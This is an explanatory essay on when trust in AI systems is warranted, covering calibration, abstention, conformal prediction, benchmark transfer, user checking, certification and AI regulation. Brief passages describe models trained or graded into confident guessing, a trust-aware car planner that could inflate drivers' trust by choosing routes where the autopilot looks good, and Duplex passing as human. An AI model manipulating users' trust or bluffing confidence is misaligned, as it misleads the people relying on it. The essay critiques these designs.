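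ECE has known flaws. Real confidence scores take many values, so researchers sort them into bins, and the result depends on the bins they choose. A program can also get a good ECE without being useful. If it attached "78%" to every diagnosis, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could tell which diagnoses to check. The Brier score handles this case better. It is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), averaged over all cases, so lower is better. The program in the table scores 0.160, and the one that always says 78% scores 0.172.

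### Declining to answer

If low confidence signals likely mistakes, the program can abstain when its confidence falls below a threshold and leave those cases to a person. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to Chow's 1970 work on a "reject option". A stricter threshold lowers coverage, the share of cases the program answers, but it should also lower the error rate among those answers.

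The best threshold depends on what mistakes cost. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rule in which a right answer earns 1 − *τ*, a wrong answer loses *τ*, and abstaining scores zero. The average score is then

*coverage × (1 − error rate − τ)*

so *τ* is the accuracy at which answering breaks even. At *τ* = 0.5, a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, and at *τ* = 0.75 it costs three times as much. For the skin program:

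| Lowest confidence answered | Coverage | Error rate | Score at *τ* = 0.5 | Score at *τ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 22% | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 80% | 80% | 17.5% | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 95% | 50% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.075 |

The program should answer every case when mistakes do little harm, and decline half of them when mistakes do serious harm. Poor calibration makes it harder to choose which cases to decline. At a threshold of *τ* = 0.75, a clinic that trusted the program's stated confidence would accept diagnoses given at 80%. Those diagnoses are right only 70% of the time, so accepting them lowers the score from 0.075 to 0.06.

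A better confidence signal can make it much easier to tell which of a model's answers are right. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested Qwen-7B, a small open model, on school science questions. It compared the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer with a signal obtained by asking the model to check that answer. Switching from the first signal to the second cut the error rate among the 80% of answers with the highest confidence from 36.9% to 27.1%. With errors limited to 10%, the model could answer 46% of the questions instead of 1%. The gain was much smaller on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

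### Prediction sets with a guarantee

A program that abstains on the hardest cases gives the doctor no information about them. Split conformal prediction instead returns a set of possible answers, usually larger when the program's confidence is lower, and guarantees how often the set contains the right answer.

Suppose the skin program chooses among four diagnoses and the clinic wants the set to contain the true one 90% of the time. The clinic first sets aside 19 calibration cases, which are lesions with known diagnoses that the program did not learn from. It scores each case as 1 minus the probability that the program gave to the true diagnosis. If the program gave the true diagnosis a probability of 0.70, the case scores 0.30. A high score means that the program was badly wrong.

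The clinic then sorts the scores from smallest to largest. With *n* calibration cases and a permitted miss rate of *α*, its threshold is the score at position *(n + 1)(1 − α)*, rounded up. Here that is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th score. Suppose that score is 0.85.

For a new patient, the program assigns a probability of 0.60 to a harmless mole, 0.25 to melanoma, 0.10 to basal cell carcinoma and 0.05 to a benign keratosis. The set includes every diagnosis with a score of 0.85 or less, meaning a probability of at least 0.15, so it contains the mole and the melanoma. A program that reported only its best guess would have reported a harmless mole and omitted the possibility of melanoma.

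The guarantee holds because of a simple fact about ranks. If the new lesion resembles the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any place among the 20. The set misses the true diagnosis only if the new score comes 19th or 20th, which happens 10% of the time. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the general result:

*1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the truth) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)*

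This holds even if the program's probabilities are poor, but the sets then get longer. A set of all four diagnoses always includes the right one, but the doctor learns nothing from it.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which roughly means that the new case could have been any of the calibration cases. If the clinic calibrates on referrals from specialists and then opens the program to the public, the 90% figure is no longer guaranteed.

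### Who gets the 90%

The method's main weakness is that the guarantee is also an average over patients. Suppose the sets contain the truth for 95% of light-skinned patients, who make up four fifths of the clinic's cases, and for 70% of dark-skinned patients. The overall figure is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, as promised, but a dark-skinned patient who reads "90% guaranteed" is badly misinformed about her own chances.

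*Distribution-Free Prediction Bands for Multivariate Functional Time Series* (2021) explains why no method removes this weakness entirely. For numerical predictions, a method that guaranteed 90% coverage at every exact input, whatever the data looked like, would have to give infinitely wide ranges on average. A clinic can get a guarantee for each of a few groups by computing separate thresholds. This takes more data, since a group with eight or fewer calibration cases yields no usable threshold at 90%, and it protects only the groups the clinic chose to separate.

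The 90% is also an average over possible calibration samples. With only 19 cases, about one clinic in 12 would by chance get a threshold that gives less than 80% coverage. With 1,000 cases, coverage would typically be within about one percentage point of 90%.

### How well current models' confidence matches their accuracy

Language models can state their confidence in words, as in "I am 80% sure". In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to do this on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%.

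The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern that the average hides and that psychologists also find in people. In one test, the models guessed the age at which a person of a given sex and current age would die, and stated the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. For one year, they stated 34%, but the true probability was 10%. For 20 years, they stated 81%, but the true probability was 92%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were much better calibrated on this test, with an ECE of 3.7 points against 15 for the others.

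This pattern helps to explain the poor results in Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of 2,500 expert-level questions. In August 2025 the best model answered 25% of them correctly, and calibration errors ranged from 34 to 89 points. But the organisers had accepted questions only if leading models failed them, so the test selects for confident mistakes. An encyclopaedia entry, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, gives Scale AI's figures for February 2026, when Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 46% accuracy with a calibration error of 50 points. August's leading model also had an error of 50 points, so the top accuracy rose by 21 points without an improvement in calibration.

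The best models do well on a less adversarial test, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had Brier scores of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence each time. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models tested. The human baseline is weak because it comes from one volunteer, and the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration.

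In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 98% on simple questions about charts and answered 97% of them correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro also stated an average confidence of 98% but answered only 84% correctly. Developers rarely publish such comparisons. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though they call their review illustrative.

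Researchers can also estimate confidence from a model's internal probabilities. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled many answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. If 70 of 100 answers amount to "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. By this measure, base models, which are trained only to predict text, are well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues offer a partly proven explanation. If a model is 70% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time, it could predict text better by lowering its confidence, and training tends to make such easy improvements.

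The chatbots people use have had further training, which often damages calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that reinforcement learning to follow instructions made calibration worse, and so did having a model reason step by step. This seems to conflict with the good results for reasoning models in Michael and colleagues' test, but the two teams measured different things, and a model can state sensible probabilities even when its sampled answers are too uniform. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that training that rewarded only correct answers raised a small model's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and made its overconfidence worse. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame the way most tests are graded. "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer, so a model does best by always guessing. They want existing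 benchmarks to stop penalising uncertainty.

A model's measured internal confidence in an answer also depends on the prompt used to measure it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took fixed answers from five small open models and measured the probability of each answer's words after different prompts. The average probability was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of 20 settings, switching between these prompts changed whether internal or stated confidence was better calibrated.

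Developers can train models to be better calibrated. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a method that cut expected calibration error from 17.6 to 9.7 points on questions like those used in training, and from 30.5 to 18.2 on unfamiliar ones. The improved model was still about as badly calibrated on unfamiliar questions as the original had been on familiar ones. A confidence figure is therefore most useful when someone has checked it on questions like the user's. Other experiments test whether people use these figures well.

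### Conformal methods for free text

A prediction set can list four diagnoses, but it can't list every acceptable answer to a request for a biography. In 2024, Mohri and Hashimoto adapted the method to filter the answer instead. As *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) describes it, the system splits an answer into separate claims and gives each a confidence score. For each calibration question, people identify the false claims and record the highest score among them. The same ranking rule as before uses these scores to set a threshold, and the system deletes claims that score below it. For a new question like the calibration ones, the filtered answer has a 90% chance of containing no false claims.

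This guarantee applies to free text, but a system can satisfy it by deleting nearly everything, since an empty answer contains no false claims. The filter also treats claims as independent. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that this suits biographies but fails for reasoning, where a step may make no sense once the filter has removed the step before it. A later version keeps each step with those it depends on, but this requires knowing the true dependencies, which may be unavailable in practice.

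Another approach samples several complete answers and returns a set of them. According to *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026), the sample may contain no correct answer, in which case no threshold can help. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) presents a method that steers the model towards answers made of high-confidence claims, rather than filtering out claims afterwards. On biographies and mathematics problems, the method met the target level of factuality and produced more useful answers than filtering did.

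Conformal methods carry over to free text when people can divide an answer into claims and determine which are true, which they can't do with advice such as "You should sell your flat."

### Whether benchmark results transfer

The most serious objection to measurement is that a system's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, may be a poor predictor of its performance on a user's own tasks. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, borrows its standards from psychological testing, where a test must measure what it claims to measure and predict performance outside the test. Many benchmarks fall short of these standards, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that 27% of them relied at least partly on convenience sampling, using whatever questions were easy to get. In medicine, *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites work in which high scores on exam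 questions did not predict performance on real clinical records.

Sánchez tested six leading models on 41 questions about an invented financial firm, first giving each model only the documents that contained the answer, then the whole folder, as a junior analyst would get. Accuracy was between 4 and 18 percentage points lower with the whole folder. GPT-5.6 Sol tied for last place when given only the relevant documents but came second when given the whole folder, so a buyer could not rely even on the ranking, although with so few questions some of that change may be chance. Sánchez also warns that several of the study's conclusions depend on how the automatic grader matched answers.

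Defenders of measurement reply that users should measure a system's performance on their own cases. Conformal prediction makes this fairly easy because it needs no retraining and no access to the model's workings. *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026) uses held-out cases in this way to calibrate predictions of radiation dose for cancer treatment. The reply is convincing for a hospital, which sees many patients and soon learns most of their diagnoses. It is much weaker for the robo-adviser's client, who has only one set of savings. By the time anyone can judge the advice, both the market and the software may have changed.

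*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves that when new cases differ from the calibration cases, the loss of coverage is no greater than a weighted measure of the difference. Users can give more weight to the calibration cases they think most relevant. A small drift therefore causes only a limited loss of coverage. But nobody knows the size of the drift in advance, so a clinic can use the theorem to work out how its guarantee would weaken under drift, but not how much it has weakened.

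Proof has a similar problem when its world model is wrong. Measurement has one advantage here, because a clinic that keeps checking diagnoses will see its coverage fall when the assumption fails. Measurement is still weak against attackers, as defenders of proof point out.

Sánchez draws a different lesson from the fall in accuracy. An analyst is responsible for any report she signs, and if she relies on a model that is right 80% of the time, she takes a risk with each answer. Sánchez wants every claim to come with a "receipt", a link to the supporting document, so that the analyst can check the claim before signing.

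## The case for resting trust on the user's power to check and correct

An analyst whose model cites a source sentence for every claim doesn't need a proof about the model, or even its track record. She opens the document, reads the cited sentence, and keeps or deletes the claim. Whether she relies on an answer then depends on whether it is right, which fully meets the causal test for warranted trust. This works for tasks that nobody can formalise and for cases unlike anything in a test set.

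Trust is usually defined as accepting vulnerability, and someone who checks everything a system does is hardly vulnerable to it, so by that definition she barely trusts it. Those who base trust on the user's power to check and correct can accept this, because they want her to trust a system only as far as she can catch its mistakes or bear the consequences.

### When a check is worth its cost

Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, gives a simple rule for deciding when to check. His model concerns readers of research papers, who can ignore a paper, trust it or check it, but the rule fits any kind of advice. Let *ρ* be the chance that an answer is right, *V* the value of using a right answer, *D* the damage from using a wrong one, and *c* the cost of a check that always finds a mistake. Ignoring the answer is worth 0, and the other two options are worth

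*trust: ρV − (1 − ρ)D*

*check: ρV − c*

Checking therefore beats trusting when *(1 − ρ)D*, the expected damage from an error, is greater than *c*.

Suppose the analyst's model is right 80% of the time, a right answer saves her £30 of work, and a wrong one costs her £200. Checking an answer by searching the whole folder for its source takes an hour, which costs £50. With a receipt, the check costs £2.

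| Option | Value per answer without a receipt | Value per answer with a receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | £0 | £0 |
| Trust unchecked | −£16 | −£16 |
| Check | −£26 | £22 |

The model is worth £22 an answer to her with receipts, but she should ignore it without them, even though it is equally accurate in both cases. This is the best argument for resting trust on checking, because it shows that checking can make a mediocre system worth using.

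Real checks miss some errors. If she catches only 60% of the model's errors, the value of checking falls from £22 to £6, and if she catches fewer than 45%, she should go back to ignoring the model. An undo function helps by reducing *D*. If she can correct a wrong claim for £5, trusting the model unchecked is worth £23, slightly more than checking it.

Without the undo function, she would stop checking under this rule once the model is right more than 99% of the time, because the expected damage is then below £2 and not checking saves money. Her trust would then rest on the model's record, and she would not be checking if the model got worse.

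### Designs that help people check and correct

Many systems explain their decisions, and their designers hope that a person who sees a bad reason will reject the answer. If a program diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a smudge outside the lung, the doctor should be suspicious. Other systems attach evidence to the answer that the user can check. She can look up a quotation, run a test that a piece of code must pass, or redo an intermediate step of a calculation. She still has to judge whether the quotation supports the claim and whether the test covers what she needs.

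Some designs, which researchers call cognitive forcing, make the user answer first, or wait, before showing the system's advice or explanation. People who see a recommendation first tend to anchor on it, and an answer of their own gives them something to compare it with. If a person and a program are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they agree on 65% of questions and are right on 98% of those. The person can then spend her effort on the questions where they disagree. But she has to do every task herself, which removes much of the reason for having the program.

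A user can also have control over the output. A robo-adviser might let the client cap the share of risky assets or remove a fund, which limits the damage from bad advice even if she can't tell it is bad.

Control is harder with agents, which carry out many steps on the user's behalf. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, tried nine agent systems and found that most ran a whole task without asking for confirmation. Some paused only when they were stuck, for example because they lacked login details. Some systems let the user take over at any time, but she had to keep watching to know when to do so. One participant in their first study said that if she had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself".

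Zhou and colleagues observed that most participants handled errors by reviewing the result, tracing the mistake, correcting it and having the agent redo the later steps. Their model places checkpoints to minimise the expected total time. A simpler version shows the trade-off between time spent checking and time spent redoing work. A task has 30 steps, each taking half a minute and carrying a 2% chance of error. A check takes one minute and always reveals any error. If there is one, the agent redoes everything since the previous check.

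| When the user checks | Expected time |
|---|---|
| After every step | 46 minutes |
| After every 10 steps | 22 minutes |
| Only at the end | 29 minutes |

The calculation assumes that the agent can redo any step. If step 12 is paying a non-refundable deposit, the user has to approve it beforehand.

### Why most explanations do not help

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only if they let a person verify the answer. Most explanations instead describe how the system reached its answer.

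Their favourite example is a maze. An AI system draws a route through it. A person might need several minutes to find a route herself, but she can trace the system's route in seconds, and if it crosses a wall, she knows it is wrong. They compare this to NP-complete problems, where finding a solution can take exponentially long but checking a proposed one is quick.

Suppose a system has to say whether a film review is positive. It answers "positive" and highlights a phrase praising the special effects. The phrase is in the review and is positive, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The highlight makes the wrong answer look credible, and the user can't detect the mistake without reading the whole review. Highlighting works well for a factual question such as where Einstein was born, because the user can confirm the answer "Ulm" from one highlighted sentence in a trusted source.

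A bad explanation isn't strong evidence that the answer is wrong either, since the answer may be right for the wrong reason. A user who judges the answer by its explanation may therefore reject a correct one. Even if she avoids that error, she has to solve the problem from scratch, so the system has saved her no time.

When people can verify answers, even a very poor system is useful. Fok and Weld imagine a program that sorts images into a thousand classes and is right 10% of the time, and a user, Blake, who is right half the time. If Blake can always tell when the program is right, he uses those answers and does the rest himself. His accuracy rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%.

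Fok and Weld's list of 29 past results fits their theory, since explanations allowed verification in the only five clear cases where people and AI together did better than either alone. But Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the results were already public, so the list is weaker evidence than a prediction made before the results were known.

The theory also implies that checking works only in a narrow range of cases. In the maze, an illegal route shows that the system's argument is bad, but there may still be another way out. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to one proves little, because the user needs the shortest route to each. When chance affects the outcome, no explanation lets the user verify a prediction in advance. A robo-adviser's client can confirm that the adviser recorded her age correctly and that a fund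 charges 0.2% a year, but not that the fund will do well.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people choose between doing a task alone, checking the system's answer and simply accepting it by weighing the effort of each option against what they stand to gain. On this account, people who accept wrong answers often do so because checking seems to take too much effort, and cognitive bias doesn't make overreliance inevitable. An explanation that takes as long to check as the task takes to do gives them no reason to start checking. For example, they might skip a written argument about a passage if reading the argument takes as much effort as reading the passage.

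The account makes predictions that do not obviously follow from the anchoring story. Explanations should reduce overreliance more on hard tasks, where they save more work, and when they are easy to read. Higher pay for correct answers should also reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes because they could vary the difficulty of the task and the difficulty of checking the explanation separately. They used larger mazes to make the task harder, and they showed the same route either as a highlighted line or as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which takes much longer to check. Their results mostly agree with the account.

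### Who bears the cost of checking

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI system, or hand it over and check the result. In its example, she succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. If she hands over every task, catches every error and redoes those tasks herself, the success rate is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.75, or about 91%, much higher than either achieves alone. However, the person who decides whether to check is often not the one who bears the consequences of mistakes.

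But suppose she is so bad at spotting the AI's errors that checking isn't worth the effort. In the same illustration, she gains 8 points from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the institution gains 14 or loses 12. If the effort of doing the task herself takes away 2.5 points, she gets 2 points on average by doing it and 3.1 by handing it over unchecked. The institution's payoff falls from 6.75 to 4.9. She hasn't misjudged anything, so telling her that AI systems make mistakes wouldn't change what she does. A slightly more skilled colleague might check carefully, because in this model small differences in skill can produce abrupt changes in behaviour.

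A user's power to check depends on circumstances as well as skill. *Alignment Debt* (2025) points out that checking takes longer and costs more for people with unreliable connections, expensive mobile data, few local reference sources or no access to paywalled journals. For example, a nurse in a rural clinic can't use a receipt that links to a journal she can't open. The same models also tend to be less dependable for people in these circumstances, because the training data has gaps.

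A further problem is volume. In Kuhle's model, AI makes papers easy to write while readers' attention stays fixed, so each check uses attention that readers need for a growing number of other papers. As the effort of writing a paper approaches zero, so does the share of papers that readers check, and they use or ignore a paper based only on its author's reputation. With the analyst's figures, she would still be able to check but would almost never do so. She would accept everything from a source that is right more than 87% of the time and ignore everything else.

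Kuhle notes that the trend reverses if AI reduces the work of checking faster than the work of writing. Proofs that a small program can check are an example. Asking a second language model to review the first is less reassuring, because their errors may overlap. Kuhle cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which, on one leaderboard, two models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong.

### What a system can tell its user

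A system can give its user many kinds of information besides evidence for an answer. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, survey "assurances", which they define as any property or behaviour of a system that can raise or lower a user's trust. They separate "hard" assurances, such as the formal evidence engineers give to a certifier, from "soft" ones, which are cues that designers deliberately build for the user.

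They sort soft assurances into seven classes, from those integral to how the system works to those that designers can add afterwards. Their running example is a driverless vehicle that leads a convoy through a road network while evading a pursuer, with a human supervising remotely. The table lists the classes in that order.

| Class of assurance | Example from Israelsen and Ahmed |
|---|---|
| Value alignment | The vehicle has learned to avoid dangerous situations, and the supervisor sees it take fewer risks than older models |
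| Interpretable model | The supervisor reads the decision tree behind an unexpected turn |
| Human-like behaviour | The vehicle makes a movement towards a road that it can't take, so the supervisor sees why it chose another |
| User interaction | The supervisor reports where the pursuer is, and the vehicle uses this in its plan |
| Self-assessment | The vehicle reports high confidence in its planning on an unfamiliar road network |
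| Visualisation | A display shows how sensor errors could affect the mission |
| User's own assessment | The supervisor sees a high speedometer reading on a stationary vehicle and concludes that its wheels are spinning |

The classes differ greatly in how much they let the supervisor check. If she can read the decision tree, she can test the vehicle's choice against her own knowledge. The confidence report is useful only if the vehicle's confidence is calibrated. Human-like behaviour is the most doubtful class. Israelsen and Ahmed include Google Duplex, a program that booked a table by telephone in 2018 and said "um" so naturally that the person who answered took it for a human caller. Saying "um" may well raise trust, but it is unrelated to whether the program gets the booking right.

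Users also respond to things nobody meant as an assurance. In one example, a robot's old tyres make it look unsafe, so the user disregards a display that correctly describes its abilities.

### Planning around the user's trust

If a designer can predict how a user's trust will change, a system can take that trust into account when it plans. Yu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*, built such a planner for an automated car. The car drives through a small town where it may meet a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck, and the driver can take over at any time. Drivers who trust the car less take over more often, and each driver's trust then changes depending on what the driver did and how well the car handled the situation.

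No sensor can measure trust, so Yu and colleagues treat it as a hidden quantity on a scale from 1 to 7. They use a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for choosing actions when part of the situation can't be observed. The planner stores a probability for each level of trust and updates it during the journey. The figures for how trust changes and when people take over come from an earlier online study with 100 participants.

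They then write requirements that mention trust in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. One of them is, in slightly simplified notation,

*(¬LowTrust) U ◇(G ∧ ◇(J ∧ ◇(L ∧ HighTrust)))*

Here *¬* means "not", *U* "until", *◇* "eventually" and *∧* "and". The car must visit junctions *G*, *J* and *L* in that order. The driver's trust must not be low along the way and must be high on arrival at *L*. *HighTrust* means a probability of at least 0.5 that the driver's trust is 6 or 7. The requirement to avoid *LowTrust* is weaker than it sounds, because *LowTrust* holds only if it is certain that trust is at the bottom of the scale.

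The planner combines the trust model with a small automaton that records which parts of the requirement the car has met. It then looks for the route choices most likely to satisfy the whole formula. The best achievable probability for this formula was 84%.

Yu and colleagues tried the method on 21 students in a driving simulator. Each student took two routes chosen to account for trust and two that were the shortest available. The trust-aware routes met the requirements 85% of the time, against 77.5% for the shortest routes, and average trust was 4.60 against 4.39. Yu and colleagues report no test of whether such small differences could be due to chance.

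If the difference is real, drivers came to trust the autopilot more even though the same autopilot drove both kinds of route and had not become any better at avoiding a truck. By the causal test, that extra trust is unwarranted. A planner with a target for trust could do harm by choosing roads where the autopilot looks good, leaving the driver too relaxed to take over when a truck appears.

One reply is that the driver trusts the car with the whole journey, including the choice of route. If the planner avoids roads that the autopilot handles badly, the journey is safer and the car has earned some of her trust. This is fair, but she loses that benefit when she picks a route herself, and she still has the confidence she gained on the planner's routes.

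Israelsen (2017), in an earlier draft of the survey, *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, argues that a person is not a puppet, because no effect on her trust can force her to act. Advertising can't force people to act either, but they still object to misleading advertisements.

In their later survey, Israelsen and Ahmed make the better suggestion that designers aim for appropriate behaviour rather than a level of trust, partly because people may not act in line with the trust they report. For the car, the requirement would be that the driver takes over when the autopilot is likely to fail and otherwise leaves it alone.

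Designers could also include upper limits on trust in the formula. Yu and colleagues mention misuse from misplaced trust as a reason for writing trust into specifications, but both of the requirements they tested set only a minimum level of trust. The same logic could be used to require that the probability of high trust stay below 0.5 whenever the car approaches a type of incident it often handles badly. To write that rule, engineers would need to measure how often the autopilot fails at each type of incident. The driver cannot see which rule the manufacturer chose, so she would need somebody with access to the software to check for her.

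## The case for resting trust on outside certifiers

Most people can't assess a proof or a benchmark for themselves. A robo-adviser's client, for example, couldn't tell whether a test on 1,000 invented customers is relevant to her own savings.

In other fields, people handle this problem by relying on experts. A patient takes a pill without reading the trial reports because a regulator's staff have read them, and a passenger boards a plane without inspecting the wings. Tausch and colleagues point out that explanations and training courses, two common ways of helping people to trust AI appropriately, put the burden of judging correctly on the user. A certificate moves most of that burden to someone with the skill to judge. It also saves work. A million clients who each spent ten hours studying an adviser would spend ten million hours in total, and many would still get it wrong, while a small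 team of specialists could do the job properly in a few thousand.

The client still has to decide whether to trust the certifier, but this is easier than judging each product herself. There are far fewer certifiers than products, and a certifier that has assessed 400 products has a record that journalists and rival firms can search for bad products it approved. By the causal test, the client's trust is warranted if the certifier would have refused to certify a faulty adviser and the client would have responded to the refusal.

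### What a certifier examines

Under the EU's AI Act, the certifier is a "notified body", an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products under EU law. In the procedure set out in *Annex VII*, published by the European Commission, the body first examines the firm's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, developing and testing AI systems, and decides whether they meet the Act's requirements.

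The body then examines the particular AI system. The firm hands over its technical documentation and, where relevant, gives full access to the data it used to train and test the system. The body can ask for more evidence or tests, and it must run its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the firm's. It can examine the trained model, including its parameters, only after it has exhausted every other reasonable way of checking the system, whereas a verifier needs the model from the start.

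If the system passes, the firm gets a certificate, which may carry conditions. If it fails, the body must give detailed reasons, and if the training data were at fault, the firm must retrain the system before applying again. After approval, the body periodically audits the firm to check that it still follows its procedures, and can test the system again.

This procedure combines an inspection of the firm's process with tests of the system's behaviour. A certifier could also check a formal proof, which Annex VII does not mention. For a robo-adviser, the three kinds of certification would work as follows:

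| What the certifier does | What a pass supports | What the certifier can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inspects the firm's procedures and records | The firm builds, tests and repairs its products in a sensible way | A fault that the procedures don't catch |
| Runs the adviser on cases the firm has not seen | The adviser is right at about the measured rate on similar cases | Rare faults and new kinds of client |
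| Reruns the proof checker and reads the specification | The adviser meets the rule for every input the rule covers | Anything the rule leaves out |

Reading the specification is a larger part of the third job than it sounds, because only someone who knows about investment can judge whether a score below 30 is a sensible definition of a cautious client.

### A sound process and a faulty product

Suppose the firm behind the toy adviser, which asks for a client's risk score and time horizon, wants no cautious client to have more than 40% of her money in risky assets. The firm tests each new version on 10,000 past clients, has a second engineer approve the results, and logs every complaint. All of those past clients had medium time horizons, between 0.2 and 0.8 on the firm's scale, and the adviser never breaks the 40% limit for such clients.

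The firm follows its procedure perfectly, an auditor confirms this, and the certificate is accurate. Then a cautious client who needs her money straight away signs up, and the adviser puts half of it into risky assets. A good auditor might have asked whether the firm's future clients would resemble its past ones, but that would have meant judging whether the tests were good enough, not just confirming that the firm ran them.

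Tausch and colleagues stated this limit in the text they wrote for their imaginary robo-adviser, FinBot. The certified version came with a statement that an outside body had checked its standards and processes, and a warning that this "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". The formally verified version came with a warning that the proof did not cover standards and processes. Real seals rarely come with such warnings, and customers may read too much into a seal, as Houston and Taylor found in 1999 with an early one for online shops.

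### When a seal carries information

Economists and marketing researchers use signalling theory to analyse seals. A seller knows more about its product than a buyer does, and a signal is an action that reveals whether the seller is good or bad. The signal works only if it costs a bad seller more than a good one, since otherwise both will send it.

Suppose 80 of 100 robo-advisers are sound and 20 are faulty, and a certifier passes 95% of the sound ones and 30% of the faulty ones. If every firm applies once, 76 sound advisers and 6 faulty ones get the seal. A client who chooses an adviser with the seal then has a 93% chance of getting a sound one, up from 80%.

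Whether a faulty firm applies depends on what it stands to gain. Let *B* be the value of the seal to a firm in extra business, *c* the cost of an application, and *p* and *q* the chances that a sound and a faulty adviser will pass. A firm gains on average from applying if its chance of passing, multiplied by *B*, is greater than *c*. Only the sound firms will apply if

*c / p < B < c / q*

If an application costs €50,000, this holds when the seal is worth between about €53,000 and €167,000. In that range the seal is an excellent signal, because faulty firms don't find it worthwhile to apply. If customers come to value the seal so much that it is worth €200,000, faulty firms apply too. If they can keep applying until they pass, every adviser ends up with the seal and the client is back at 80%. To keep them out at the same fee, the certifier would have to get *q* below 25%, so the test has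 to become stricter as the seal becomes more valuable.

The formula also shows that if *p* and *q* are equal, no value of *B* separates the two kinds of firm, however high the fee. A sound verifier never passes an adviser that breaks the rule, so *q* is zero, and proof would remain a good signal of compliance with the rule even if it took almost no time or computation. Tausch and colleagues therefore seem to give the wrong reason when they suggest that formal verification should be the signal least open to misuse because it takes so much of both.

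That is true only of a proof that somebody has checked. Any firm, honest or not, can put "formally verified" on its website. Ordinary users therefore still need certifiers, although proof makes the certifier's job easier.

Repeated applications are also a practical problem. The AI Act addresses one form of them by requiring a firm to declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with any other notified body.

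### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires an outside certifier for only some high-risk systems. Under *Article 43*, makers of high-risk biometric systems, such as those that identify people remotely, must use a certifier called a notified body if they have not fully applied the official technical standards or if no such standards exist. Otherwise they can choose to assess themselves. Firms assess themselves for the other high-risk uses on the Act's main list, which include hiring and credit scoring, though the European Commission can change this later. AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, goes through the existing procedure for that product, with the AI requirements added.

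The requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law nicknamed the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the main list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Lawmakers' stated reasons include delays in writing the standards and setting up national authorities. Most systems already on the market by those dates will stay exempt until their makers significantly change the design, but makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

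Annex VII does not require a formal specification. A firm could offer a proof, and a notified body could perhaps request one, since it can ask for "further evidence", but neither has to.

Illinois goes further than the EU in one respect, because its developers can't choose to assess themselves. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report that Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It is the first US state law to make large AI developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the requirement applies to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year and that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems.

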